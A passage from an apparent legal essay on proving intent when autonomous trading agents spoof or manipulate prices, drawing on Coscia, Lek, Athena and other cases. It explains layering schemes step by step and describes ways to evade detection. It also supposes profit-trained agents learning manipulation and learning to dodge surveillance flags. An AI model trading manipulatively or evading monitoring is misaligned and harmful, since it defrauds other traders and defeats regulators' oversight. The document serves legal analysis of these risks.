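# Intent and Liability for Market Abuse by Autonomous Trading Agents

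## What market abuse law asks about intent, and how trading agents work

Market manipulation means trading or placing orders in a way that sends false signals about an asset's supply, demand or price. Together with insider trading, it makes up most of what lawyers call market abuse. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices it for shares and other securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) does so for futures, swaps and commodities. The main US securities statutes date from 1933 and 1934, when people made every trading decision, and most US rules against manipulation still depend on what a person intended.

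That becomes awkward when no person made the decision. A trading agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and places orders itself, can settle on a pattern of orders that would be illegal if a person had meant its effect. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, writing in April 2026, cited academic studies in which agents found manipulative and collusive strategies without human direction. Whether anybody has then broken US law depends on the state of mind that the particular rule requires, and on whether a court can find it in one of the people behind the agent. (European law avoids much of the difficulty, because its main prohibition does not require proof of intent.)

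### The order book and a worked example of spoofing

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the orders waiting to trade. The book ranks buy orders (bids) from the highest price down and sell orders (offers) from the lowest price up. If two orders have the same price, the earlier one goes first. A trade happens when someone accepts a price already in the book. The gap between the best bid and the best offer is called the spread. Firms called market makers quote on both sides all day and earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the offer.

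Traders also use the order book to predict prices, since a large number of shares on offer suggests that the price is about to fall. In spoofing, a trader exploits this by placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone executes it. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices.

Here is an invented share, before and after a layering trader sets to work.

| Price | Book before | Book with the trader's orders |
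|---|---|---|
| $20.05 | – | sell 3,000 (false) |
| $20.04 | – | sell 3,000 (false) |
| $20.03 | sell 1,000 | sell 4,000 (3,000 of them false) |
| $20.02 | sell 1,000 | sell 1,000 |
| $20.00 | buy 1,000 | buy 1,000 |
| $19.99 | buy 1,000 | buy 1,000 |
| $19.98 | – | buy 1,000 (genuine) |

The trader actually wants to buy 1,000 shares at $19.98, two cents below the best bid. The false offers raise the number of shares for sale from 2,000 to 11,000. Traders bidding $20.00 and $19.99 conclude that a large seller has arrived, and they withdraw. A fund that has to sell 1,000 shares that minute sells them at $19.98, the best bid left. The trader cancels the false offers of 9,000 shares, waits for the book to recover and then reverses the scheme. This time the trader makes a genuine offer of 1,000 shares at $20.04, places false bids at $19.99 and below, and cancels those bids once a hurried buyer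 has bought the shares.

The profit is six cents a share, or $60. An honest market maker who bought at $20.00 and sold at $20.02 would have made $20. The other $40 came from the fund, which sold for two cents a share too little, and the later buyer, who paid two cents a share too much. These sums are small, but a program can repeat the cycle all day.

Real schemes look much the same. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al* (2017), Judge Denise Cote quoted a trader's 2012 email to Samuel Lek, the head of a New York brokerage. The trader explained that when the market is at 90.09 bid and 90.14 offered, a ladder of buy orders from 90.10 upward pushes the price to 90.20. The trader sells a large block at that price, cancels the buy orders, pushes the price down to 90.05 with a ladder of sell orders, and buys the block back. The SEC alleged that Avalon, the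 day-trading firm where this trader later led a group, used such schemes hundreds of thousands of times between 2010 and 2016. The SEC won at trial in November 2019 (SEC Actions, *SEC Prevails in Manipulation Case*).

A lawful trader might place and cancel exactly the orders in the table. Suppose a market maker holds 9,000 shares, offers them at three prices, and bids $19.98 for 1,000 more in case the price dips. When a seller accepts that bid, the market has just fallen and the market maker's offers are based on an out-of-date price, so a careful firm cancels them and posts new quotes. The messages to the exchange and the gain on the purchase are identical, and the difference is that the market maker would have been content to sell 3,000 shares at $20.03.

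When the CFTC was preparing its guidance on spoofing, the Futures Industry Association warned that many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones unless the agency required manipulative intent, according to the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices* (2013) objected that the definition of spoofing was too broad because most bids and offers probably end in cancellation. That objection overlooks the word "intent" in the definition, which excludes a trader who hopes for an execution and later changes course. Still, it shows how heavily the definition relies on intent to separate spoofing from ordinary cancellation. Repetition helps to establish intent, because thousands of ladders, each cancelled just after a small order on the other side has gone through, are much harder to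 explain innocently than a single cancelled ladder.

### The states of mind that US law requires

In US securities fraud law, the guilty state of mind is called scienter. It means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and most courts extend it to recklessness. Recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care that presents a danger of misleading others, where the person knows of the danger or it is too obvious to miss. Some rules against manipulation require something other than scienter.

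| Provision | Conduct it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates apparent activity in a security or moves its price | The purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices in the purchase or sale of securities | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud in the offer or sale of securities | Scienter |
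| Securities Act, sections 17(a)(2) and (3) | Untrue statements, and business practices that operate as a fraud, in the offer or sale of securities | Negligence suffices |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing on futures and swaps markets | Intent to cancel before execution |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulative devices and schemes to defraud in commodities, futures and swaps | Intent or recklessness |
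| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Direct manipulation of a price | Specific intent to influence the price |

The definition of scienter comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), a case about auditors. Leston Nay, president of a Chicago brokerage, had taken customers' money for escrow accounts that did not exist, and a rule that only Nay could open his mail helped hide the fraud. The customers sued the brokerage's accountants, Ernst & Ernst, for failing to notice the mail rule. They lost because they accused the accountants of "inexcusable negligence" and expressly not of fraud. Section 10(b) prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", which the Court read as describing deliberate conduct.

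Four years later, the SEC argued that it did not have to prove scienter when it sought only an injunction. In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency must prove scienter under section 10(b), Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1), but not under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3). Section 17(a)(3) forbids any practice which "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit", and the Court read this as concerning the effect on investors rather than the culpability of the person responsible. Rule 10b-5 contains almost the same phrase but still requires scienter, because the SEC issued it under section 10(b) and the Court had decided in 1976 that the rule could reach no further than that statute.

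Section 17(a)(3) looks like the SEC's most promising provision against an agent whose orders mislead the market although nobody meant them to. But it covers offers and sales, not purchases, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1980 that it had never decided whether private investors could sue under section 17(a). To prove negligence, the SEC would also have to show that a person fell short of ordinary care, perhaps by skipping a test that a competent firm would have run.

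Both decisions left open whether recklessness counts as scienter. Most federal appeals courts have since held that it does, including the Second Circuit, which covers New York and hears many of the important securities cases. This may matter more for trading agents than anything else in the table, because someone who watches an agent layer orders in a simulation and connects it to a live market anyway could be reckless without wishing to deceive anyone.

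Section 10(b) requires a manipulative act as well as scienter. The Second Circuit's *ATSI Commns v. Shaar Fund; ATSI Commns v. Wolfson* (2007) describes such an act as market activity aimed at deceiving investors about how other participants value a security. Courts generally identify it by asking whether a transaction sends a false pricing signal. ATSI, a struggling telecoms company, had sold investors preferred shares that they could convert into more common stock the further its price fell. It accused them of driving the price down by short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). The court held that heavy short selling is not manipulative in itself and that the complaint did not specify what the investors had sold or when. It added that in some cases only scienter separates manipulation from legitimate trading, so pleading it carefully is especially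 important. A private plaintiff must allege facts that make an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

In the later brokerage case, Lek's lawyers argued that Avalon's orders could not deceive because they were live and anyone could trade against them. Cote replied that conduct that looks legal on its face can still be manipulative, and that the SEC had alleged coordinated patterns designed to mislead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to take the allegations as true. They were unusually detailed, and included the email with its prices, as well as messages in which Avalon's owner advertised the firm to traders as one of the few places that still tolerated layering. An agent leaves a complete log of its orders, which is far more than ATSI had to offer, but it may leave nothing like those messages.

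In the same ruling, Cote followed earlier decisions that count bids and orders as "transactions" under section 9(a)(2), so the provision can cover an order that is later cancelled. The provision also requires a purpose of inducing others to trade. Proving this requires evidence of manipulative motive and willfulness, which courts normally infer from the circumstances.

In 2021 the Second Circuit revived claims against Credit Suisse over hedging trades made on the open market. Quinn Emanuel's *Is Hedging Market Manipulation?* (2021) takes the decision to mean that ordinary hedging becomes manipulation if the firm specifically intended it to move the price. A federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw reports an old doubt about such rules, which is that manipulation defined only by purpose may deter itself, because a trader who buys to push a price up will probably push it down again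 by selling. This reasoning applies well to someone who simply buys and sells one share, but much less to spoofing, where the orders that move the price cost nothing once the trader cancels them. It also doesn't fit the other scheme alleged against Avalon, which was to lose money on shares deliberately in order to make more on the matching options.

Congress added the spoofing ban for futures and swaps in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section defines the offence as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition does not require an intent to deceive, and the CFTC refused the industry's request to add one. In an earlier proposal, from 2011, the agency also said that reckless trading would not be spoofing, that good-faith cancellations would be lawful, and that a single instance could be enough. On that reading, the ban requires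 less than scienter because the trader need not want to mislead anybody, but also more because recklessness is not enough and the trader must have planned the cancellation when placing the order.

Rule 180.1 partly fills the gap because it covers manipulative schemes carried out recklessly. A firm that recklessly let an agent spoof might therefore face a claim under the rule even if the spoofing ban did not apply. Rule 180.2 is harder to use. Labaton's *Analyzing Proper Pleading Standards* sets out a four-part test for commodity price manipulation: the ability to influence market prices, a specific intent to do so, an artificial price, and proof that the defendant's conduct caused that price. The test does not require fraud, but recklessness does not satisfy its intent requirement.

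### Three kinds of trading system

How easily a court could find any of these states of mind depends on how the system came by its strategy.

A trading algorithm is a program that trades by rules a person wrote. If it cancels all its offers the moment its bid goes through, someone wrote that instruction, perhaps at a trader's request. Investigators can look for intent in emails and testimony, as they always have, and also in the code, which prosecutors used to make their case in United States v. Coscia.

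In reinforcement learning, a trading agent learns a strategy that nobody wrote. At each step the agent receives information such as the order book and its own holdings, then places an order, cancels one, or waits. It then receives a number called the reward, usually the change in the value of its account. Over many thousands of rounds, often in a simulated market, training adjusts the agent so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely.

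In the worked example, honest market making earns a reward of 20 per cycle and layering earns 60. But a large buyer may accept the false offers. If this happens with probability p, and the agent must then buy back the 3,000 shares it sold for three cents more per share, it loses 90. The average reward from layering is then 60(1 − p) − 90p, or 60 − 150p, which is more than 20 when p is below about 27 percent. In a market where large buyers turn up less often than that, training will favour layering if the agent ever discovers it by chance. The reward does not depend on whether an order is genuine, and no programmer had to think of the scheme.

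People still choose such an agent's reward, the actions open to it and the market in which it trains, but these intentional choices are further removed from any individual order. A developer who rewarded the agent for moving prices would have supplied the intent more or less directly. If the reward is profit alone, evidence of knowledge is likelier than evidence of intent. It would show who examined the agent's behaviour after training, what they saw, and whether they kept it running. Opacity is probably the lesser obstacle to finding intent, although Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, blames the "black-box" nature of these systems. An engineer who understood every number in the network could explain why the agent layers its orders and still be unable to identify anyone who intended it to do so.

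The third kind of system is an agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Surrounding software gives the model a goal in plain words and tools for reading prices and placing or cancelling orders. The model's output includes requests to use those tools. The software carries out the requests and returns the results to the model for the next step.

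Here, the instructions are the first place to look for intention. A person who types "push the price up before you sell" has left evidence as plain as the email to Samuel Lek. "Make as much money as you can" is less clear evidence of an intention to manipulate the market. The firm running the agent may also have given it standing instructions, and the model's developer will have trained it to follow some kinds of request and refuse others.

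Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they act, and that text may state that a row of large offers will frighten other traders into selling. US law has no settled rule that treats a program's text as anyone's state of mind, even when it reads like a confession, and the written reasons may not match the process that produced the order. The text is safer evidence against a person who read it and let the agent continue.

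### Who might answer for an agent, and whether a court has decided

Four parties could be responsible for what an agent does in a market. The user is a private customer who connects an agent to a personal brokerage account, chooses its goal and provides the money. A deploying firm does the same on a larger scale, normally with staff assigned to monitor the agent's trading. The developer built the agent or its underlying model and may never learn what it trades. The broker sees every order and passes it to the exchange. One company can have several of these roles, as when a trading firm trains an agent for its own use. For any company, there is also the question of attribution, the legal rule by which one party's act or state of mind counts as another's.

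The case against Lek Securities, a broker, shows how a broker can be liable for assisting a manipulator. The SEC alleged that the firm installed a control to block trading when orders on one side of the market outnumbered those on the other by 10, then raised the limit to 100 for Avalon within a week. Cote held that even routine brokerage amounts to substantial assistance to a manipulator if the broker has the required knowledge. A company that controls a violator can also be liable, with no particular state of mind required, unless it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation.

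Both routes, though, require a violation by someone else. If an agent devised the scheme and no human had scienter, there may be no section 10(b) violation that a broker could have assisted or a company could be liable for. The claim that Lek itself violated section 17(a)(3) by giving Avalon access to the market does not depend on another party's violation.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a manipulative strategy that an agent devised for itself. In July 2026, Husch Blackwell lawyers wrote on LexBlog that it was unclear who, if anyone, has the required mental state when an autonomous agent makes the decisions. They were still waiting for CFTC guidance or enforcement actions to clarify this. A December 2024 advisory on AI from CFTC staff had reminded firms that existing duties apply to AI systems but did not explain how the intent requirements apply to those systems. Joe Hall,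 a partner at another firm, traces the problem to the design of the doctrine, which he describes as "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" in a passage quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*.

United States v. Heppner does not involve a trading agent, though some web posts present it as the missing decision. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, faces charges over the alleged looting of more than $150 million from a company called GWG Holdings, according to Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER*. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on whether prosecutors could use Heppner's written exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. O'Melveny (2026) reports that he found attorney-client privilege did not protect the exchanges, because they were not confidential, and that the separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply, because no lawyer had directed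 them. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the ruling too broadly, since the judge applied ordinary privilege principles and did not hold that using AI always forfeits protection. The ruling has one practical consequence for trading agents, which is that prosecutors may be able to read a conversation in which a user tells a consumer chatbot what the trades are for.

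## United States v. Coscia: intent read from a program's design

In October 2014, a federal grand jury in Illinois indicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. It was the first federal prosecution for spoofing. Software had placed and cancelled the orders, so the jury had to infer Coscia's intent from what he had asked a programmer to build and how the software traded. After a seven-day trial in 2015, the jury convicted him on every count, and the judge later sentenced him to three years in prison.

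Coscia appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Kenneth Ripple upheld the conviction in an opinion that courts and regulators still cite. (The CFTC had already reached a civil settlement with Coscia in 2013, and the UK's regulator had acted against him under rules closer to the European ones.)

### What the programs did

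Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the designer Jeremiah Park. They ran the kind of layering scheme shown in the worked example above, buying and selling in turn. The small order Coscia wanted to trade was sometimes for only five futures contracts, while the large orders on the other side of the book could be for 50 or more.

Ripple followed one round of trading in copper futures. The software offered five contracts at 32755, meaning $3.2755 a pound, which was above the market price. It then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, and Coscia sold the five contracts at 32755. Next, the software bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed large offers totalling 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell, Coscia bought his five contracts, and the software cancelled the large offers.

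The whole cycle took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick, the smallest amount by which the price of copper futures can move. On five contracts of 25,000 pounds each, a tick is worth $62.50. But the software repeated the cycle tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, starting in August 2011. It placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

That money came from other traders, many of whom also used algorithms. A witness from Citadel told the jury that the firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Another firm's witness put its losses at $10,000 in an hour, and a third estimated losses in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

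### The evidence of intent

Nobody disputed that Coscia had cancelled nearly all of the large orders, but the spoofing ban required prosecutors to prove that he intended to cancel them when he placed them. The most direct evidence of that intent came from Park.

Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. Park understood this as a wish to provoke a reaction from other firms' algorithms. (Park was a witness for the prosecution. Whether a programmer can be liable too came up in a later case, United States v. Thakkar.)

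Park also explained the conditions on which the software cancelled a large order:

- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- somebody had filled part of the large orders
- somebody had completely filled the small order.

The time limit proves little by itself, since many lawful orders expire quickly. The other two conditions are more revealing. A trader who wants to sell 50 contracts and has just sold 10 would not normally cancel the remaining 40 because of that sale, although a nervous market maker might. And if the large order was a genuine attempt to trade, it is hard to see why the program would always cancel it when a small order on the opposite side filled. Ripple held that the three conditions, read together, clearly indicated an intent to cancel.

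The CFTC questioned Coscia about this design before the criminal case. He said he had watched the screen for years and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. Asked why the software cancelled large orders that were about to be filled but did not protect small orders in the same way, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that cancelling reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense.

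Finally, the jury saw statistics from the two exchanges where the software ran, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). The charges covered only the CME trading.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders or overall trading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of large orders filled, CME | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share of large orders filled, ICE | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
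| Large orders left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size divided by average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |
| Share of all cancellations in Brent crude futures on ICE | 96% | 4% for everyone else together |

The gap between the fill rates of Coscia's small and large orders is the most persuasive of these figures. On the CME, a small order was about 445 times as likely to be filled as a large one. He placed both kinds in the same markets within the same second, so market conditions cannot explain much of the difference. ICE's compliance director, John Redman, testified that traders mostly use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader Redman's team had looked at in that period whose small and large orders had completely different cancellation rates.

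An appeals court asks only whether any rational jury could have found the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt, and Ripple thought this jury "easily" could. He added that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but that the jury was entitled to consider all of it together.

The opinion also treats the intent behind the program's design as Coscia's intent for each order. Coscia did not consider 450,000 orders one by one, and he may not have seen most of them, but Ripple wrote that he placed them with "the present intent to always cancel". The reasoning works because Coscia had decided in advance what would happen to every large order, and the software only carried out that decision.

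### The defence arguments

Like Lek's lawyers, Coscia's argued that the orders were real and not deceptive, because anyone could trade against them and Coscia had to honour the trades. The large orders stayed open long enough for other traders to trade against them, and thousands of trades resulted. At times the orders exposed Coscia to as much as $50 million in risk.

Ripple replied, borrowing a phrase from the prosecutors' brief, that the argument "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". The orders were binding, but they gave a false impression of supply and demand because Coscia did not want to trade them. The occasional fill did not change that, because the failure of a scheme to avoid fills 0.08 percent of the time is not evidence that its designer wanted those fills.

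Ripple had to distinguish two earlier decisions that had favoured traders whose bids were open to acceptance. In *United States v. Radley*, traders had bid for propane and bought it when sellers accepted. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe*, a court had refused to infer from later cancellations that traders had never meant their orders to execute. Neither case involved a program written to move the price with large orders while keeping those orders from being filled. The second decision matters for learned strategies because it shows that a court may decline to infer intent from cancellations when it has no testimony like Park's.

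Coscia argued that the spoofing ban is too vague under the Constitution to support a criminal conviction. The statute covers anything "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing, followed by a description in brackets. The defence read that phrase as a reference to an industry definition that did not exist. The CFTC had issued no rule defining the term, and Congress had left almost no record of its meaning. Ripple held that the words in brackets define spoofing, so Coscia needed no other source to know what the law forbade.

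The defence also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, and argued that prosecutors could therefore call almost any firm's cancellations spoofing. Ripple answered that someone whose conduct clearly falls within a law cannot complain that it might be unclear for others. He added that the requirement of intent protects ordinary traders, because prosecutors may bring a charge only if they believe a jury will find that the trader planned to cancel the order when placing it. The figures also support the court more than the defence, because if other firms fill about 2 percent of their orders, that is still 25 times the rate for Coscia's large orders on the CME.

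The hardest part of the argument concerned lawful orders with cancellation built into them. A fill-or-kill order must trade in full immediately or be cancelled. A stop-loss order sells only once the price reaches a chosen level, and an iceberg order shows the market only part of its size. Ripple answered that all of these are designed to trade in certain circumstances, whereas Coscia's large orders were designed to evade execution. He also wrote that traders cancel lawful orders only after a later event, while a spoofer never intends the order to trade.

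That last distinction is imprecise, because Coscia's software also waited for an event, either a time limit or a fill, before cancelling. The cases differ more clearly in the purpose of the order while it is open. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade, whereas Coscia wanted to avoid trades in his large orders and had his software cancel them as soon as they began to fill.

The point came up again when three former JPMorgan precious metals traders appealed. Two of them, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, argued that any intent to cancel was conditional on whether the order on the other side traded first. In *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan* (2025), Judge Kirsch and two colleagues upheld all the convictions.

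### If the software had learned to cancel

Suppose first that Coscia asks for a decoy, as he did, but Park trains an agent by reinforcement learning and lets it learn when to cancel. The code would no longer contain the cancellation conditions, but Park could still testify about the conversation, and the statistics would still show that Coscia got what he asked for. A conviction looks about as likely as before.

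Now suppose the conversation never happened either. Coscia asks only for an agent that makes money in futures, Park rewards it only for profit, and it learns to place large orders and cancel them. The Michigan experiments, described below, show that agents can learn to spoof in this way. The prosecution would lose much of its case, even though the orders are the same.

| Evidence at Coscia's trial | What remains if the agent learned from profit alone |
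|---|---|
| Park's account of a "decoy" | Nothing. Park would testify that nobody mentioned one |
| Cancellation conditions in the code | No written rule, though tests of the agent may reveal a similar pattern |
| Coscia's theory about lopsided markets | Nothing, unless he studied the agent's trading |
| Fill rates, order sizes and time in the book | All of it |
| Other traders' losses | All of it |

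If Coscia had used a learned agent, he and Park would have been better witnesses for the defence than for the prosecution. "That's just how it was programmed" was a poor answer from Coscia because he had commissioned the program, but someone who deployed a learned agent could truthfully say much the same thing.

In *Artificial Intent* (2019), Collin Starkweather and Izzy Nelken, two consultants who work on trading disputes, anticipated this problem. They noted from the trial transcript that Coscia had given Park instructions in "if/then" form, such as to bid for 10 contracts if the market was two ticks wide. Anyone who reads such rules can tell what the program will do and what its author wanted, but a neural network has no such rules to read. They asked who would be responsible if a team built a trading model that began to spoof contrary to its design, and left the question open.

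An investigator could recover some of what the code no longer shows by running the trained agent in a simulated market, varying one condition at a time and recording when it cancels orders. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning also continually estimate the future reward from their current state. If that estimate drops whenever someone fills one of the agent's large orders, the agent has learned to treat the fill as a loss, much as Coscia did. This would be good evidence that the orders were not placed to be filled, but it would be evidence about the agent, and the statute applies to "any person" who spoofs.

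If Coscia also read the trading logs after a week, saw that the agent was filling a third of its small orders and almost none of its large ones, and left it running, a prosecutor could argue that he now intended the cancellations. In the real case, his intent came from a decision about the software as a whole, and a decision to keep an agent running likewise covers every order it will go on to place.

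The owner of any high-frequency trading program knows that it will cancel most of its orders, and this knowledge does not make the owner a spoofer. The prosecutor would probably have to show that Coscia understood what the large orders were for. An email in which an engineer explained their purpose to him would show much of what Park's testimony showed in 2015. Without such evidence, his knowledge of the cancellation rate fits recklessness better than intent, and recklessness does not satisfy the spoofing ban.

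### Whether statistics alone could carry a conviction

Trading data alone can probably prove intent in principle, at least for a human trader or a program with rules that a person wrote. US law allows juries to infer intent from circumstances, and the Seventh Circuit has acknowledged that direct evidence of intent is usually hard or impossible to get. Coscia's large orders filled 0.08 percent of the time and his small orders 35.61 percent, and a gap that wide, repeated over hundreds of thousands of orders, leaves few innocent explanations. However, prosecutors have generally brought more than trading data, and the JPMorgan case suggests why.

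Smith and Nowak entered their orders by hand. Kirsch recounts that a finance expert examined 100 episodes of their trading. Other traders filled 0.18 percent of the contracts in Smith's suspected spoof orders and 79.11 percent of those in his genuine ones. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22 and 90.11 percent. These gaps are about as wide as Coscia's. The two men did not seriously contest that their trading looked like spoofing, but argued that it was also consistent with innocent behaviour.

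The government answered with testimony from three former colleagues who had admitted to spoofing. One, John Edmonds, testified that Smith and Nowak had taught him to spoof, and that Smith swore when somebody traded against an order he had meant to cancel. Another, Christian Trunz, testified that he had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen for the same reason. The jury still announced after a week that it was deadlocked. It returned guilty verdicts only after the judge told the jurors to keep trying, and it acquitted both men of conspiracy. In 2018 another jury had acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS metals trader, of a spoofing conspiracy charge.

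Regulators can find spoofing on less evidence, at least when a case settles. In May 2026, the CFTC's order *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental* found that Lebental, the head of a bank's trading desk in New York, had spoofed about 50 times in 2019. He placed orders he wanted to trade, mostly for Treasury bonds, and then placed orders on the other side of the market in Treasury futures, whose prices move closely with bond prices. He cancelled the futures orders shortly after the first orders traded.

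The order describes this pattern and, citing Coscia's case, concludes that Lebental intended to cancel from the start. It mentions no messages, witnesses or code. Lebental neither admitted nor denied the findings, paid $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban, so no judge or jury tested whether the pattern was enough to prove intent. The CFTC is likely to bring more such cases. In March 2026 its enforcement director, David Miller, named spoofing among the agency's enforcement priorities and said it might refer suitable cases for prosecution, according to Clifford Chance's *CFTC Enforcement Director Outlines Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

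The evidence against Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, was very different. According to the SEC's complaint of June 2026, Wang manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, US-traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies. One morning in January 2023, he placed a series of offers to sell 100 shares of Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese manufacturer, and cancelled most of them within four seconds. The best offer fell from $7.38 to $7.04. He then bought 4,400 shares through his wife's account at a different brokerage, did the reverse the next day, and made about $1,270.

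Wang's notes made his intent easy to establish. They list "how much I can push the bid up!!" as a factor in choosing what to trade, and they include excuses to use if anyone asked about his orders. He also told postal inspectors that he had tried to walk the price to his advantage. He pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud in the Justice Department's parallel case, which covered more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit over $1.3 million, according to Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers.

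The notes also show how a spoofer can weaken the statistical evidence. Wang planned to randomise his trade sizes and holding times, trade less often and accept some losses as cover. Because he split the scheme between two brokerages, neither firm could see both sides of it. A trader has to plan a deliberate disguise, and Wang's planning became evidence against him. An agent penalised in training each time a surveillance system flagged its orders might learn the same disguise without leaving a plan that could be used as evidence.

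Trading statistics alone, however extreme, should not be enough to convict the owner of a learned agent of spoofing. The inference from Coscia's fill rates to his intent assumed that somebody had chosen the pattern. With a learned agent, a jury could reasonably believe that training on profit produced the same numbers without anyone choosing them. The statistics would be more useful for showing what the owner must have noticed. A firm responsible for 96 percent of the cancellations in a market would struggle to claim that nothing had looked unusual, and that could support a civil claim for recklessness under CFTC Rule 180.1.

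## Athena and Knight Capital: when a firm is liable for its algorithm

The jury in Coscia's case had only one person's intent to consider, because he had commissioned the software and kept the profit. In most trading firms, different people write the programs, watch the trading and check that it is lawful, and regulators often charge the company. On October 16, 2013, the SEC penalised Knight Capital, a large broker, after a software fault sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market. On October 16, 2014, it penalised Athena Capital Research, a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, for manipulating closing prices with an algorithm that worked as its staff had planned. Both firms settled without admitting the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

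### Athena's purchases in the last two seconds

Nasdaq ends each trading day with an auction that sets the closing price of every stock listed there. Many funds send orders to trade at that price, whatever it turns out to be. When these buy orders exceed the sell orders, or the reverse, the stock has an imbalance. In 2009 Nasdaq began announcing imbalances at 3:50 p.m. so that other traders could fill them before the close at 4:00.

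Athena used software to fill these imbalances. When a stock had too many buyers, the firm placed an order to sell them the missing shares in the auction, and spent the next ten minutes buying those shares in the ordinary market. It made money whenever the closing price was higher than the average price it had paid. According to White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014), Nasdaq set the auction price close to the last price in the ordinary market, so Athena could earn more by pushing that last price up.

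Athena pushed up closing prices with an algorithm that staff called Gravy. Suppose, using invented prices, that Athena has to sell 10,000 shares at the close and buys 4,000 of them early at $20.00. In the last two seconds, Gravy buys the other 6,000 at an average of $20.02 and drives the price to $20.04, where the auction closes. Athena has paid $200,120 and receives $200,400, a profit of $280. If it had bought all 10,000 shares at $20.00 without moving the price, it would have made nothing. The investors who bought from Athena in the auction paid $400 too much, of which $280 went to Athena and $120 to the people who sold to Gravy. Athena bought or sold nearly 60 percent of what it needed in the final two seconds, according to the passages of the order reprinted in Durden's *HFT Firm Athena Engaged In Massive Closing Price Manipulation* (2014).

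The SEC (2014) found that Athena traded this way on almost every day from June to December 2009, in thousands of stocks. The firm had only about $40 million in assets, but its trades made up more than 70 percent of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. The evidence of scienter came from Athena's own messages. The trading volume alone would not have proved fraud under section 10(b), because a trader who must deliver shares at 4:00 may have honest reasons to buy late.

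The most damaging evidence was probably an April 2009 email in which an Athena manager told a colleague and the chief technology officer to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". Gravy had traded only about a quarter of the shares Athena wanted, and the price had not moved, which would have pleased an honest buyer. Staff had also compiled a spreadsheet of the average price move that Gravy caused in each stock. In August 2008 an analyst reported a day's profit of $5,300 and the largest price moves, 12 cents in one stock and 0.41 percent in another.

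Nasdaq then sent an automated warning that it would report suspicious closing orders to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. The chief technology officer forwarded it to two managers with the words "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose", and the trading continued (Mayer Brown, *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading*, 2014).

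Unlike Coscia, Athena wanted its orders to trade, and they did. Only the purpose of the late buying made it unlawful, so the SEC depended even more on the emails than Coscia's prosecutors did on Park's testimony. A learned agent might well discover the same timing, since a late purchase that lifts the auction price also raises the reward. Its firm would have the same volume figures but no such emails. Mayer Brown advised trading firms to document the lawful reason for any pattern that could look manipulative. A firm with a learned agent would find this difficult, because nobody there would have chosen the timing.

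### Knight's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's losses to its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete, and in 2005 Knight had moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

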